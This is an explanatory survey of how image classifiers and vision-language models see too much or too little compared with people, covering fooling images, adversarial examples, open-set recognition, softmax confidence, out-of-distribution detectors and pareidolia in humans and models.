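# How machine vision sees too much or too little compared with people

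## What does it mean for a machine to see too much or too little?

Machine vision is the field of computing in which programs extract information from images. Its most studied task is classification, in which a program called a classifier assigns each image to a category such as "goldfinch" or "garbage truck". Classifiers now match or outperform people on standard tests, but they also make errors that people hardly ever make. Sometimes they see too much. Classifiers have labelled a pattern of yellow and black stripes "school bus" with near-certainty, where people see only stripes. They can also see too little. When Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues altered 20 pixels of a handwritten 3 so that people read it as a 5, some classifiers still labelled it 3 (*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, 2020). Such errors also happen outside the laboratory.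 For example, a school's security system mistook a crisp packet for a gun.

"Seeing" here is shorthand for a classifier computing a label from numbers. "Too much" and "too little" describe how that label compares with the one people would give.

### From pixels to a label

An image reaches a classifier as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for the strengths of red, green and blue. The classifier, nowadays almost always a neural network, puts these numbers through many layers of arithmetic, whose settings its developers have tuned on a large stock of labelled examples. The layers reduce the pixels to features, a shorter set of numbers that summarises the image, and a last layer turns the features into one score per category. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

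$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score for category $i$, $K$ is the number of categories and $e$ is about 2.718. The category with the largest probability becomes the label, and that probability is the classifier's confidence.

Suppose a classifier has only three categories and gives a photograph the scores 5 for "husky", 2 for "tabby cat" and 1 for "bagel". Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 per cent. If a photograph of a carpet gets 1, −2 and −3, every score is 4 lower, but the probabilities are the same because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Confidence therefore measures how far one category leads the others on the list, not how much evidence the image holds for that category. Bendale and Boult (2015) point out in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that the probability of "baseball" can rise merely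 because the other categories' scores fall, since this shrinks the denominator.

The probabilities also have to sum to 1 over a fixed list of categories, called a closed set, so some category always ranks highest. In one of Bendale and Boult's examples, a network labelled a photograph of rocks "baseball". They found that rejecting labels whose confidence fell below a threshold helped only somewhat, because many unfamiliar images get high confidence, especially those built to fool the network. Adding an "other" category would require training examples of everything else in the world, which nobody can collect. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) divides more elaborate fixes into those that train the network with an option to reject and those that process the features or scores of a finished network.

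Vision-language models relate images to text, which lets users change the list of possible labels at will. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and similar models turn each image or piece of text into a string of numbers, called an embedding, so that a picture of a dog and the word "dog" land close together. To classify an image, the model picks the label whose embedding is nearest to the image's. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues argue in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) that such a model is still limited to the labels it is given at the moment of use. They ran six models on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, the standard test collection with 1,000 categories, once with all the labels and once without the correct one, so that every answer in the second run was wrong. The models' confidence scores separated the two runs poorly. With a confidence threshold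 loose enough to keep 95 per cent of the correct answers, about half of the answers that passed were errors. With one strict enough to make 95 per cent of the passing answers correct, fewer than 12 per cent of the correct answers passed. The test is hard because similar labels stay on the list, such as "malamute" when "Siberian husky" is removed. However, lengthening the list did not solve the problem, since more labels led to more misclassifications.

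Generative vision-language models, the kind behind today's chatbots, answer in free text, so they can use names that are on no list. For example, a model might write "pines in the snow" for a picture officially labelled "pine tree" (Snaebjarnarson, 2025, *Taxonomy Aware Evaluation of Vision Language Models*). These models can also reply that none of the options fits, though they may rarely do so. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) describes a test on dog photographs in which "None of the above" was the only correct option. When the other options contained no breed names, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it in 3.8 per cent of cases and InternVL 2.5-8B in 33.5 per cent. Both models are small by current standards.

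### Four mismatches

Let $f(x)$ be the label a model gives to an image $x$, and $O(x)$ the human label. Tramèr and colleagues call $O$ the oracle. A standard classifier can return only the ordinary categories, but the oracle can also return a "garbage class", written $\bot$, for images that people would decline to label.

That asymmetry produces the plainest mismatch, in which $f(x)$ is a category although $O(x) = \bot$. People will say that a photograph of a brown shag carpet shows no dog, but a classifier with a hundred breeds on its list might label it "Irish terrier" with 90 per cent confidence. An image that people cannot recognise but a classifier labels with high confidence is called a fooling image. The photograph is also an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the model's training data.

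Excessive sensitivity means that $f$ changes while $O$ does not. Take a photograph of a husky that people and model both label correctly, and shift the brightness of each pixel by an amount too small to notice. If the model's answer moves from "husky" to "toaster", it has reacted to something that makes no difference to people. Tramèr and colleagues define the deliberate version by two conditions on the altered image $x^*$:

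$$f(x^*) \neq f(x), \qquad \|x^* - x\| \leq \varepsilon$$

The double bars denote the size of the alteration, and $\varepsilon$ is a limit that experimenters assume is small enough not to change the human label. An adversarial example is an input that someone deliberately makes so that the model's label differs from the human label. Most research on adversarial examples has dealt with such tiny alterations.

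If someone replaces the husky with a cat, keeping the same snow and trees, $O$ changes to "cat". If $f$ stays at "husky", the model shows excessive invariance. Perhaps it used snow as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the category. In symbols, $f(x^*) = f(x)$, while $O(x^*) \neq O(x)$ and $O(x^*) \neq \bot$. The last condition excludes ruined images, such as a husky smeared into a grey blur, which has lost its human label without gaining another. Tramèr and colleagues again cap the alteration at $\varepsilon$, because otherwise any cat that the model mistakes for a husky would count, and the definition would include every ordinary error. Painting in a whole cat would usually exceed their cap, but excessive invariance in the everyday sense has no such limit.

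The choice of $\varepsilon$ assumes that no alteration smaller than $\varepsilon$ changes what people see. If one does, a model that ignores every alteration up to that size will be wrong about it, so fixing excessive sensitivity can cause excessive invariance.

The remaining mismatch is in how specific the categories are. Most people will call the husky a dog, while the classifier will call it a Siberian husky, and both labels are defensible. People tend to prefer a middle level, called the basic level, which lies between "animal" and "husky". The appropriate level also depends on the picture. Park, Wang and Yu (2025) observe in *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition* that a distant bird may merit only "bird", while a close-up can justify "bald eagle". *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) therefore uses six grades instead of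 just right and wrong, including "less specific", "generic" and "more specific".

When the model's label is wrong, how wrong it seems to people depends on the same hierarchy of names. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) separates minor from major mistakes by ImageNet classifiers. "Great Pyrenees" for a kuvasz, another large white dog, is minor; "jigsaw puzzle" for dough is major. An ordinary accuracy score treats calling the husky a malamute and calling it a cat as equal errors, although only the second gets the category that people treat as basic, "dog", wrong.

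Models can miss category boundaries that people notice, even when they don't have to name anything. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes a test in which people and models pick the odd one out of three pictures. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people chose the starfish, but most vision models chose the cat because they relied on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

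Researchers study these problems under separate names: open-set recognition and fooling images, adversarial robustness, invariance and shortcuts, and fine-grained and hierarchical classification. No established use of "granularity mismatch" seems to cover them all. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses "granularity" to mean the level of a label in a hierarchy. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes mismatched granularity between training images and their paired text. Outside vision, *When F1 Fails* (2025) applies the phrase to programs that cut a dialogue into more topics than human annotators did, and *WiC is Not WSD* (2026) applies it to language models that divide the senses of a word more finely or more coarsely than people do.

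Broadly, a model sees too much or too little when it differs from people in the image detail it uses, the evidence it needs before naming something, or how specific its categories are. Of the four mismatches, excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance are differences in detail, the carpet example is a difference in evidence, and "dog" versus "Siberian husky" is a difference in specificity.

### The human label as a standard

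According to *WiC is Not WSD*, a substantial part of the models' apparent errors on word senses may reflect ambiguous labels or disagreement about where one sense ends, rather than model failure. In vision, $O(x)$ has the same weakness. Experimenters can't ask everyone about an image, so they ask a few people and choose a rule for combining their answers. Tramèr and colleagues counted a digit as changed when more than 70 per cent of their labellers agreed on a new label. A stricter threshold could only have shortened the list of changed digits.

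Even careful people can disagree about what an image shows. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images that two classifiers labelled differently, for instance as "lion" and "golden retriever". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, ten per image. An individual's choice matched the majority view of the other participants about 86 per cent of the time, so a model that always agreed with the majority would still differ from about one individual answer in seven.

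The four classifiers used to make the images matched participants between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time. The design forces the average to 50 per cent, because the two classifiers for an image always give opposite answers, so exactly one of them matches the participant. A more informative comparison uses 17 classifiers that had no part in making the images. They agreed with participants 67.3 per cent of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time.

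People also differ in what they know, so a husky breeder and a passer-by would supply different versions of $O$. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that a trained annotator outperformed the best classifier of the day by about 1.7 per cent on 1,500 images. Most human errors came from fine-grained categories and not knowing that a category was on the list.

The results of an experiment depend as much on the question as on the person who answers it. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) notes that most people don't routinely know the names of a hundred dog breeds, so experimenters cannot ask them to choose among 1,000 categories. Its experiments offered 16 basic categories and translated the classifiers' answers into the same 16. A participant who would have said "husky" had to say "dog", so the results could not show any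 difference in specificity. Reznik and colleagues offered two labels and no "neither". Participants could mark an answer as a guess, but $O(x)$ could never be $\bot$, so the experiment tests where people draw the line between lions and retrievers, but not whether they would have named either one unprompted.

The official labels in a test collection contain errors. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports that LLaVA-OneVision, a generative model answering freely, scored 62.0 per cent against the original ImageNet labels and 70.6 per cent against re-annotated ones. A gap of a few points between a model's answers and "human" labels is therefore weak evidence of a mismatch between machine and human vision. The human label is a much more reliable standard for the carpet or the barely altered husky, because hardly anyone would dispute the answer.

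### Why people expect machine categories to match their own

Mueller (2020), in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, proposes that users assume a machine's cognition works like human cognition, a habit he calls cognitive anthropomorphism. This extends an earlier argument by Clifford Nass and colleagues that people treat computers socially, much as they treat other people.

Mueller's best example is dogs, because the ImageNet list contains more than 100 kinds of dog and dozens of kinds of bird, but no plain "dog" or "bird". A classifier with that list has to give an unfamiliar dog some breed, and an answer such as "Chesapeake Bay Retriever" suggests a precision that the system does not have. The same answer from a person would be good evidence that they knew the breed, since someone unsure would just say "dog", but the classifier's answer depends partly on which labels the list happens to include.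 The list has the opposite problem with food, where it includes "pizza" and "bagel" but neither "pepperoni pizza" nor "food". Training on a hierarchy of categories did not solve this in Mueller's tests, where a noisy picture of a hammer was commonly labelled "product" or "metal".

People choose how specific a name to use based on their shared purpose. "Pliers" is usually enough, Mueller notes, but if a master electrician asks for pliers, the apprentice may reasonably reply "which one?" An image classifier receives only the image, with no information about what the name will be used for.

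Mueller's article is a commentary that draws on decades of experiments on human categorisation and on his laboratory's trials of commercial classifiers. It does not measure how many users hold the expectation, or how firmly. The hypothesis is still plausible, partly because machine categories often resemble human ones. Mueller suspects that this resemblance comes more from training sets, which people designed, than from similar underlying processing. If he is right, the expectation will be accurate for ordinary photographs but will mislead users on unusual ones, where they have had the least chance to correct it.

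## Why do image classifiers name objects in meaningless images?

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) introduced the term "fooling images" in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* and showed that such images are easy to produce. The networks they used are now outdated, but later researchers have fooled newer ones in the same way.

### The 2015 experiment

Nguyen and colleagues used two networks. LeNet reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale scans, and misread 0.94 per cent of them. AlexNet sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories, and its top answer was wrong 42.6 per cent of the time.

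They searched for images with an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves candidates through random change and selection. It kept the best image so far for each category. At every step it copied one of these images, altered the copy at random and ran it through the classifier. If the classifier's confidence in any category was higher for the copy than for that category's best image, the copy replaced that image. Confidence was the only criterion, so the procedure neither favoured nor penalised images that people could recognise.

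The algorithm stored images in two ways. With the direct encoding, it started from random noise and altered each pixel value separately, so the results look like television static. With the pattern-based encoding, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position. One change to that network alters the whole image, and its built-in functions, such as sine waves, produce symmetry and repetition. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already bred recognisable pictures with this encoding by repeatedly picking the ones they liked. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped their algorithm would produce recognisable objects too.

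LeNet was easier to fool. With either encoding, its median confidence reached 99.99 per cent within 200 generations. The pattern-based images it classified as 1 tended to contain vertical bars, and those it classified as 2 tended to contain a horizontal bar in the lower half, but they did not look like handwritten digits.

Static images mostly failed to fool AlexNet. After 20,000 generations, their median confidence across the 1,000 categories was 21.59 per cent, although 45 categories had an image with at least 99 per cent. The pattern-based images reached a median of 88.11 per cent in only 5,000 generations. That is close to the median of 86.7 per cent that *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports for real photographs AlexNet classified correctly, and well above the 33.7 per cent for those it classified incorrectly.

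Evolution searches slowly because it tries changes at random. Nguyen and colleagues also used gradient ascent, which calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's confidence, adjusts all the pixels to raise it, and repeats. They started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise and produced mostly unrecognisable images that the classifier labelled with 99.99 per cent confidence.

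Many of the pattern-based images also received the same label from networks that were not used to produce them. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting values gave the same label to 64.4 per cent of each other's images, though both had at least 99 per cent confidence in only 6.1 per cent. The overlap was smaller between networks of different designs. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet, a more accurate network, to 20.7 per cent of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet did so for 17.3 per cent of AlexNet's. These rates are still far above chance, given 1,000 possible labels. When the search used the average confidence of three networks, it still found images with at least 90 per cent average confidence for 231 categories within 4,000 generations.

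Training MNIST classifiers to recognise fooling images did not stop new ones from fooling them. Nguyen and colleagues added 6,000 fooling images to the training set under a new label, "fooling image", and trained a new network. They then evolved images against that network, added some of those to the training set, and repeated the process until they had 15 networks. Median confidence in the evolved images dipped to 72.52 per cent for one network, but was 99.15 per cent for the fifteenth.

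On ImageNet, one round of retraining on 9,000 fooling images cut the network's median confidence from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that pattern-based images are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder in the fooling class. It had apparently learned to detect the style of the pattern-based encoding rather than the absence of an object.

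### Newer classifiers

*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the experiment on AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 is much deeper than AlexNet but is also convolutional, meaning that it scans an image with small filters. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates every patch to every other. Both later networks are standard research models, though far from the largest systems of 2026.

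With the original settings, static reached a median confidence of 25.9 per cent on AlexNet and 28.7 per cent on ResNet-50, but 95.1 per cent on ViT-B/16. When Gupta and colleagues let the search run about six times as long, AlexNet's figure rose to 99.9 per cent. AlexNet's apparent resistance to static in 2015 was therefore mostly due to the shorter search. ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool with either encoding, although the longer search raised its figure to about 80 per cent.

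They also introduced a much simpler method. It starts from a black image, picks a pixel and one of its three colour values at random, and gives that colour a random new value. It keeps the change if the classifier's confidence in the chosen category rises, and repeats this up to 50,000 times. The median confidence reached 96.9 per cent on AlexNet, 98.0 on ResNet-50 and 99.6 on ViT-B/16, with changes to between 1.3 and 3.6 per cent of the pixels. The images were still almost entirely black, so they contained hardly anything for a person to recognise. For ResNet-50 the mean confidence was only 79.5 per cent, because it stayed well below the median for some categories.

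Vision-language models have a related weakness. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, 2023) describes single images that score highly in CLIP for many different texts, though people find them unrecognisable or unrelated to any of the texts. Images optimised for a few captions also scored highly for many others with related meanings. Freiberger links the problem to a gap between the regions where CLIP places image and text embeddings.

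### Where the confidence comes from

The fixed list explains why even static gets a label, but not why the confidence is high. With 1,000 labels to choose from, the top one could have a probability barely above 0.1 per cent. High confidence requires its score to be much higher than all the others.

Training encourages a network to rely on colours and patterns typical of an object. It adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, usually $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The penalty depends only on how well the network separates the listed categories. If orange shapes on blue water are common in photographs of starfish and rare elsewhere, the network can lower its penalty by responding to orange on blue, whether or not the image shows five arms. The fooling image for "starfish" in the 2015 experiment had those colours. The one for "baseball" had red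 stitching on white, and the one for "remote control" had a grid of buttons.

Many of the patterns repeated such an element many times. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell, but only slightly. Real photographs seldom show so many rows of remote-control buttons, so a network that had learned the object's overall structure should have been less confident in the more repetitive version.

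Their main hypothesis is that discriminative training causes the problem. This kind of training teaches a network the probability of each label given an image, but not how likely the image itself is. The network divides the space of all possible images among its categories, including vast regions where it had no training examples. The region it assigns to "starfish" may be far larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy. An image can therefore be deep inside that region, far from the boundary with any other category, and look nothing like a starfish.

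The choice of categories also matters. Dogs and cats were among the hardest targets in the pattern-based experiment, and ImageNet has many kinds of both. One possible reason is that an image can get high confidence for "Japanese spaniel" only if it scores low for similar breeds such as "Blenheim spaniel." Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that the network was more reliable on dogs and cats because the training set had many photographs of them. Their experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

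The softmax function turns leads into confidence very steeply. Suppose that three categories have scores of 1, 0 and −1. The top category's probability is

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{0}+e^{-1}} = \frac{2.718}{2.718+1+0.368} \approx 0.665$$

If every score is five times as large, the ranking stays the same and so do the relative sizes of the gaps, but the probability becomes

$$\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5}+e^{0}+e^{-5}} = \frac{148.4}{148.4+1+0.007} \approx 0.993$$

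The change also cuts the training penalty from about 0.41 to 0.007 if the top category is correct. A network that already labels its training images correctly can therefore keep reducing the penalty by making its scores larger.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in a large family of networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), scaling up almost any input leads to a high-confidence prediction. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. These networks divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

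Now take an input $x$ and multiply all its values by a growing factor $\alpha$. The input moves outwards along a straight line. Since there are finitely many regions and each one is convex, the line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the score of category $i$ is

$$z_i(\alpha x) = \alpha a_i + b_i$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ no longer change. The lead of category $k$ over category $i$ is $\alpha(a_k - a_i) + (b_k - b_i)$, which grows without limit if $a_k$ is the largest of the $a$ values. The theorem states that for almost every $x$ and every $\delta > 0$, there are a category $k$ and a factor $\alpha$ for which

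$$\frac{e^{z_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{z_r(\alpha x)}} \geq 1 - \delta$$

The result requires only that no two categories have the same linear part in any region, a condition that Hein and colleagues think normal training is very unlikely to violate. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to reduce confidence, does not help because a larger $\alpha$ cancels the division.

Pixel values, however, are bounded, for example between 0 for black and 1 for full brightness. A valid image therefore cannot move outwards indefinitely, and the theorem does not directly apply to it. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise until a network's confidence reached 99.9 per cent. The median factor required ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST to 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. After they brought the values back into the valid range, confidence stayed above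 95 per cent for at least 98.7 per cent of the images on each of four networks. Valid images can evidently be extreme enough to produce high confidence, even though the theorem does not guarantee it.

The theorem also doesn't cover transformers such as ViT-B/16, which Gupta and colleagues found the easiest to fool, so it can only be part of the explanation. Not every classifier behaves this way. Hein and colleagues proved that a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its closeness to stored training examples, gives all categories nearly equal probabilities when the input is far from those examples.

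### What a network amplifies

In *Inceptionism*, the Google engineers Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) made the cues inside a network visible. They started with random noise and adjusted it step by step towards a category such as "banana". This worked poorly until they required neighbouring pixels to be related, as they are in photographs. Recognisable objects then appeared. The images for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells, but always with a muscular arm attached. The engineers suggest that the network may never have received a picture of a dumbbell without an arm holding it, in which case the arm would be a shortcut.

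They also tried the process without choosing a category. They gave a network an ordinary picture, selected one of the network's layers and changed the picture to strengthen whatever that layer was already responding to. Early layers produced strokes and simple ornaments. With later layers, a cloud that looked slightly like a bird became more like one, which strengthened the response on the next pass, until a detailed bird appeared. The network's training images were mostly of animals, and the clouds filled with them, including hybrids such as a "pig-snail". The results also depended on the starting picture. Towers and pagodas tended to appear on horizons, and leaves turned into birds and insects.

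These pictures are illustrations chosen for a blog post, not measurements. They result from many rounds of amplification, so they are not evidence that the network would have labelled the original cloud "bird". They do show that the network's response to a cloud contains weak traces of familiar objects, and that the training images determine which objects those are. The search for a fooling image also exploits such traces, but its result doesn't have to resemble a photograph.

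### Can people guess the label?

Researchers had called these images unrecognisable to people but had seldom tested that claim. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, objected that the comparison had also been unfair, because a classifier chooses from a list that people aren't given.

Two hundred people online saw 48 of the pattern-based images and guessed which of two labels a machine had given each one. One label was real and the other was taken at random from the other images. Participants picked the real label 74 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing, and 98 per cent of them did better than chance. Another group chose between AlexNet's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel" for a round golden blob, and 91 per cent of them beat chance. Other participants chose from all 48 labels at once. It made little difference whether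 people were told to think like a machine or just asked "What is this?". A further group was given a label and had to find the matching image among eight patches of static. Three more experiments used altered digits, photographs and three-dimensional objects instead of meaningless images.

Zhou and Firestone do not claim that participants spontaneously recognised objects. People can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is one. A classifier cannot express that difference because it can only return the best match on its list. On this view, "bagel" is a reasonable label for a golden blob if it means that the blob looks more like a bagel than like anything else on the list, and it seems absurd when we read it as "This is a bagel".

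Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the same data and found much weaker agreement than it had seemed to show. They mainly criticised the measure. With 48 images and 48 labels, guessing produces one match on average, so a participant with two matches counted as agreeing with the machine, as did half of those with exactly one. By that method, a group of people guessing blindfolded would show about 45 per cent agreement. They instead calculated the average share of images on which a participant's answer matched the machine's.

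| Task | Participants above chance (Zhou and Firestone) | Average agreement (Dujmović and colleagues) | Agreement from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Name the image, using 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Match a label to one of eight patches of static | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |

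None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels agreed with the machine on as many as half of the images. Much of the agreement came from a few images, including one that simply looks like a chain-link fence, and agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 images.

In one of their own experiments, Dujmović and colleagues showed participants ten of the images with four labels each. When the wrong labels were random, participants agreed with the network 49.8 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. Agreement fell to 28.5 per cent when the researchers picked wrong labels that shared a visible feature with the image. For example, a glowing orange curve that the network labelled "volcano" appeared with the alternatives "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The researchers chose these labels by eye to be difficult, so the lower figure does not estimate agreement in general.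 But the network's own list of 1,000 labels included all of these alternatives, and it still gave "volcano" more than 99 per cent confidence.

Agreement between people and networks also depended on the choice of image. Nguyen and colleagues evolved several images for each category, and when Dujmović and colleagues used the ones that looked least like the category, agreement fell below chance. They also made new static images to fool AlexNet and a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and participants did no better than chance on any of them. In the last experiment, they used 20 images on which ten networks largely agreed. Two networks chosen at random gave the same label more than 90 per cent of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10 per cent of the time when the alternatives were difficult.

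The two papers are compatible on the main facts. Many fooling images contain cues that people can see and connect with the label once someone suggests it. People find that those cues fit a whole group of objects, while the classifier treats them as nearly conclusive evidence for one. Zhou and Firestone are right that the fixed list of labels makes the classifier's choices look stranger than they are, but the list doesn't explain confidence of 99 per cent. Neither team let participants answer "none of these", which is probably what most people would have said about static.

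### Getting a classifier to abstain

A classifier could also abstain from giving a label. In examples from Hein and colleagues, a car would then rely on other sensors, and a diagnostic system would pass the case to a doctor. A milder option is to give a broader name, such as "animal". Bendale and Boult found that a confidence threshold is a weak defence against fooling images.

Gupta and colleagues added a background class, or "other" category, to each of their three networks, using 12,000 fooling images per network. Their method of altering single pixels still reached median confidences of 97.2 per cent or more, although they allowed it three times as many attempts. The background class worked against only one combination of image type and network, static on ResNet-50, where the median fell from 79.5 to 2.6 per cent. For pattern-based images on AlexNet, the median fell from 90.8 to 84.0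 per cent, a much smaller drop than in 2015. A likely reason is that they retrained only the last layer, which left the features that the fooling images exploit unchanged.

Theory also supports adding an extra class. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitably built extra class prevents the arbitrarily high confidence described in Hein's theorem. In a ReLU network, this class eventually dominates the ordinary ones as an input moves away from the training data. However, a valid image may never get far enough away for this to happen, because its pixel values are bounded.

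Outlier training keeps the original list of categories but teaches the network to spread its probability evenly across them when an image fits none. Hein and colleagues made half of each training batch out of blurred noise and penalised confidence on it. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, average confidence on noise fell from 82.5 to 10.0 per cent, the lowest possible value with ten categories. But when they searched for slight changes to the noise that would maximise confidence, the average was 98.5 per cent. A stronger version of the training runs this search at every step and penalises the highest confidence it finds. This reduced the average to 11.2 per cent without raising the error rate on ordinary test photographs.

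The stronger training lowered confidence much more on some unfamiliar images than on others. On photographs of house numbers, average confidence fell from 80.0 to 26.3 per cent. On CIFAR-100, a set of similar small photographs of other kinds of objects, it was still 76.4 per cent. Training on noise does little to reduce a network's confidence on unfamiliar objects that resemble the familiar ones. Hein and colleagues mention a concurrent project that trained on large collections of real images instead.

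Out-of-distribution detection adds a separate check for unfamiliar inputs without changing the classifier. Some detectors use the classifier's confidence or an "energy" value computed from all its output scores. Others use its features. A Mahalanobis detector, for example, measures how far an image's features are from those typical of the training images, adjusting for how much each feature normally varies.

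Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, compared these detectors on fooling images that began as ordinary photographs. His procedure changes a photograph drastically while keeping the classifier's confidence in its original label at nearly 100 per cent. In a pilot study, five people were asked to name the object in each image or answer "cannot tell". They were correct in 85 per cent of trials with unaltered photographs, but in only 8 or 9 per cent at the two highest levels of alteration, where they chose "cannot tell" about 80 per cent of the time. The figures are rough because each level had only 12 to 23 judgements, but the drop is too large to be explained by the small sample.

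Borji set each detector to raise a false alarm on 5 per cent of normal photographs. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the confidence and energy detectors flagged none of the fooling images, as expected, since the procedure raises the scores those detectors rely on. The Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them. Borji then changed the procedure to keep the images' features close to those of normal photographs. Detection dropped to zero, while at least 99 per cent of the images kept their label and the alterations were as large as before. A second detector, fitted to different data, failed in the same way, so an attacker would not need a copy of the one in use.

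How well the Mahalanobis detector worked also depended on the classifier. On a small transformer it caught only 43 to 50 per cent of the fooling images, even without any attempt to evade it. Both detectors also missed many unfamiliar photographs that nobody had manipulated. When Borji gave photographs of house numbers to the ResNet-18, whose ten categories are all animals and vehicles, the confidence detector flagged 53 per cent of them and the Mahalanobis detector 70 per cent.

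## What do people and models report when there is little or nothing to see?

People also find objects in images that contain none, such as a face in a cloud or an electrical outlet. This tendency to see meaningful patterns in random or ambiguous images is called pareidolia. Researchers can measure how much expectation contributes to it by removing the visual evidence, which they did first with people and more recently with models.

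### Faces and letters in noise

Gosselin and Schyns (2003), in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, showed observers white noise, in which the brightness of each pixel is set independently at random. The observers firmly believed that they saw the letter S in one experiment and a smile on a face in another. *Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework* explains the face task. Experimenters tell participants that half of the images hide a face, although none does, and participants answer "face" or "no face" to each image. Since there is no face to find, they have to compare each image with a face they remember.

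Experimenters can recover this remembered face, or template, from the answers. They average the noise images that drew a "yes" and subtract the average of those that drew a "no". The result is called a classification image:

$$C = \overline{N}_{\text{yes}} - \overline{N}_{\text{no}}$$

Suppose an observer expects two dark eyes in the upper half of the picture. The observer will say "yes" slightly more often when the noise happens to be slightly darker in those two places. The rest of the noise doesn't affect the answer, so it cancels out over many images, leaving two dark patches.

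The same reasoning works for a whole template $T$ if the observer multiplies each pixel of the noise by the matching pixel of $T$, adds up the products and says "yes" when the sum exceeds a threshold. Any noise image is a multiple of $T$ plus a remainder that contributes nothing to the sum. The remainder averages out in both groups, so $C$ is proportional to $T$. Real observers are less consistent, and one who looks for the face in a different place each time will produce a blurred classification image.

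Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, cite earlier experiments in which observers led to expect faces or letters reported them in about a third of pure-noise images. Bayes' rule shows why the instruction matters so much:

$$\frac{P(\text{face}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{no face}\mid\text{image})} = \frac{P(\text{image}\mid\text{face})}{P(\text{image}\mid\text{no face})} \times \frac{P(\text{face})}{P(\text{no face})}$$

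If the observer expects any hidden face to be very faint, a given noisy image is about as likely with a face as without one. The first factor on the right is then close to 1, and the observer's belief stays near the prior, the odds they gave before seeing the image.

*Overly Strong Priors for Socially Meaningful Visual Signals* uses this idea to compare people. Participants saw 60 images of noise alone and 40 with a face in the noise, each for three seconds. A Bayesian model fitted to their answers estimated how strongly each person expected faces. Those with stronger expectations tended to be more prone to psychosis, although all the participants were healthy. *Anomalous visual experience is linked to perceptual uncertainty and visual imagery vividness* reports that people with vivid imagery were more likely to see faces in noise. People who saw more faces in noise were also less confident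 about what they saw when something was really there, perhaps because they find it harder to tell imagined images from real ones.

People sometimes agree about what they see in a patch of noise. In *A machine learning approach to predict perceptual decisions*, seven people classified 402 noise images, and six of them called the same image a face. This is weaker evidence of a shared template than it seems, because if each person had called a third of the images faces at random, six people would still have agreed on a face in two or three of the 402.

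### Faces and animals in things

Models sometimes find nothing where people see something. For *Diamonds in the Sky*, Horovicz, Hel-Or and Moses (2026) cut 250 clouds out of 50 photographs of the sky and gave them to CLIP and to OneFormer, a program that finds and outlines objects. Neither detected an animal in any of them. In one of the clouds, 60 per cent of the people surveyed saw the sheep or the horse that the researchers' method had predicted.

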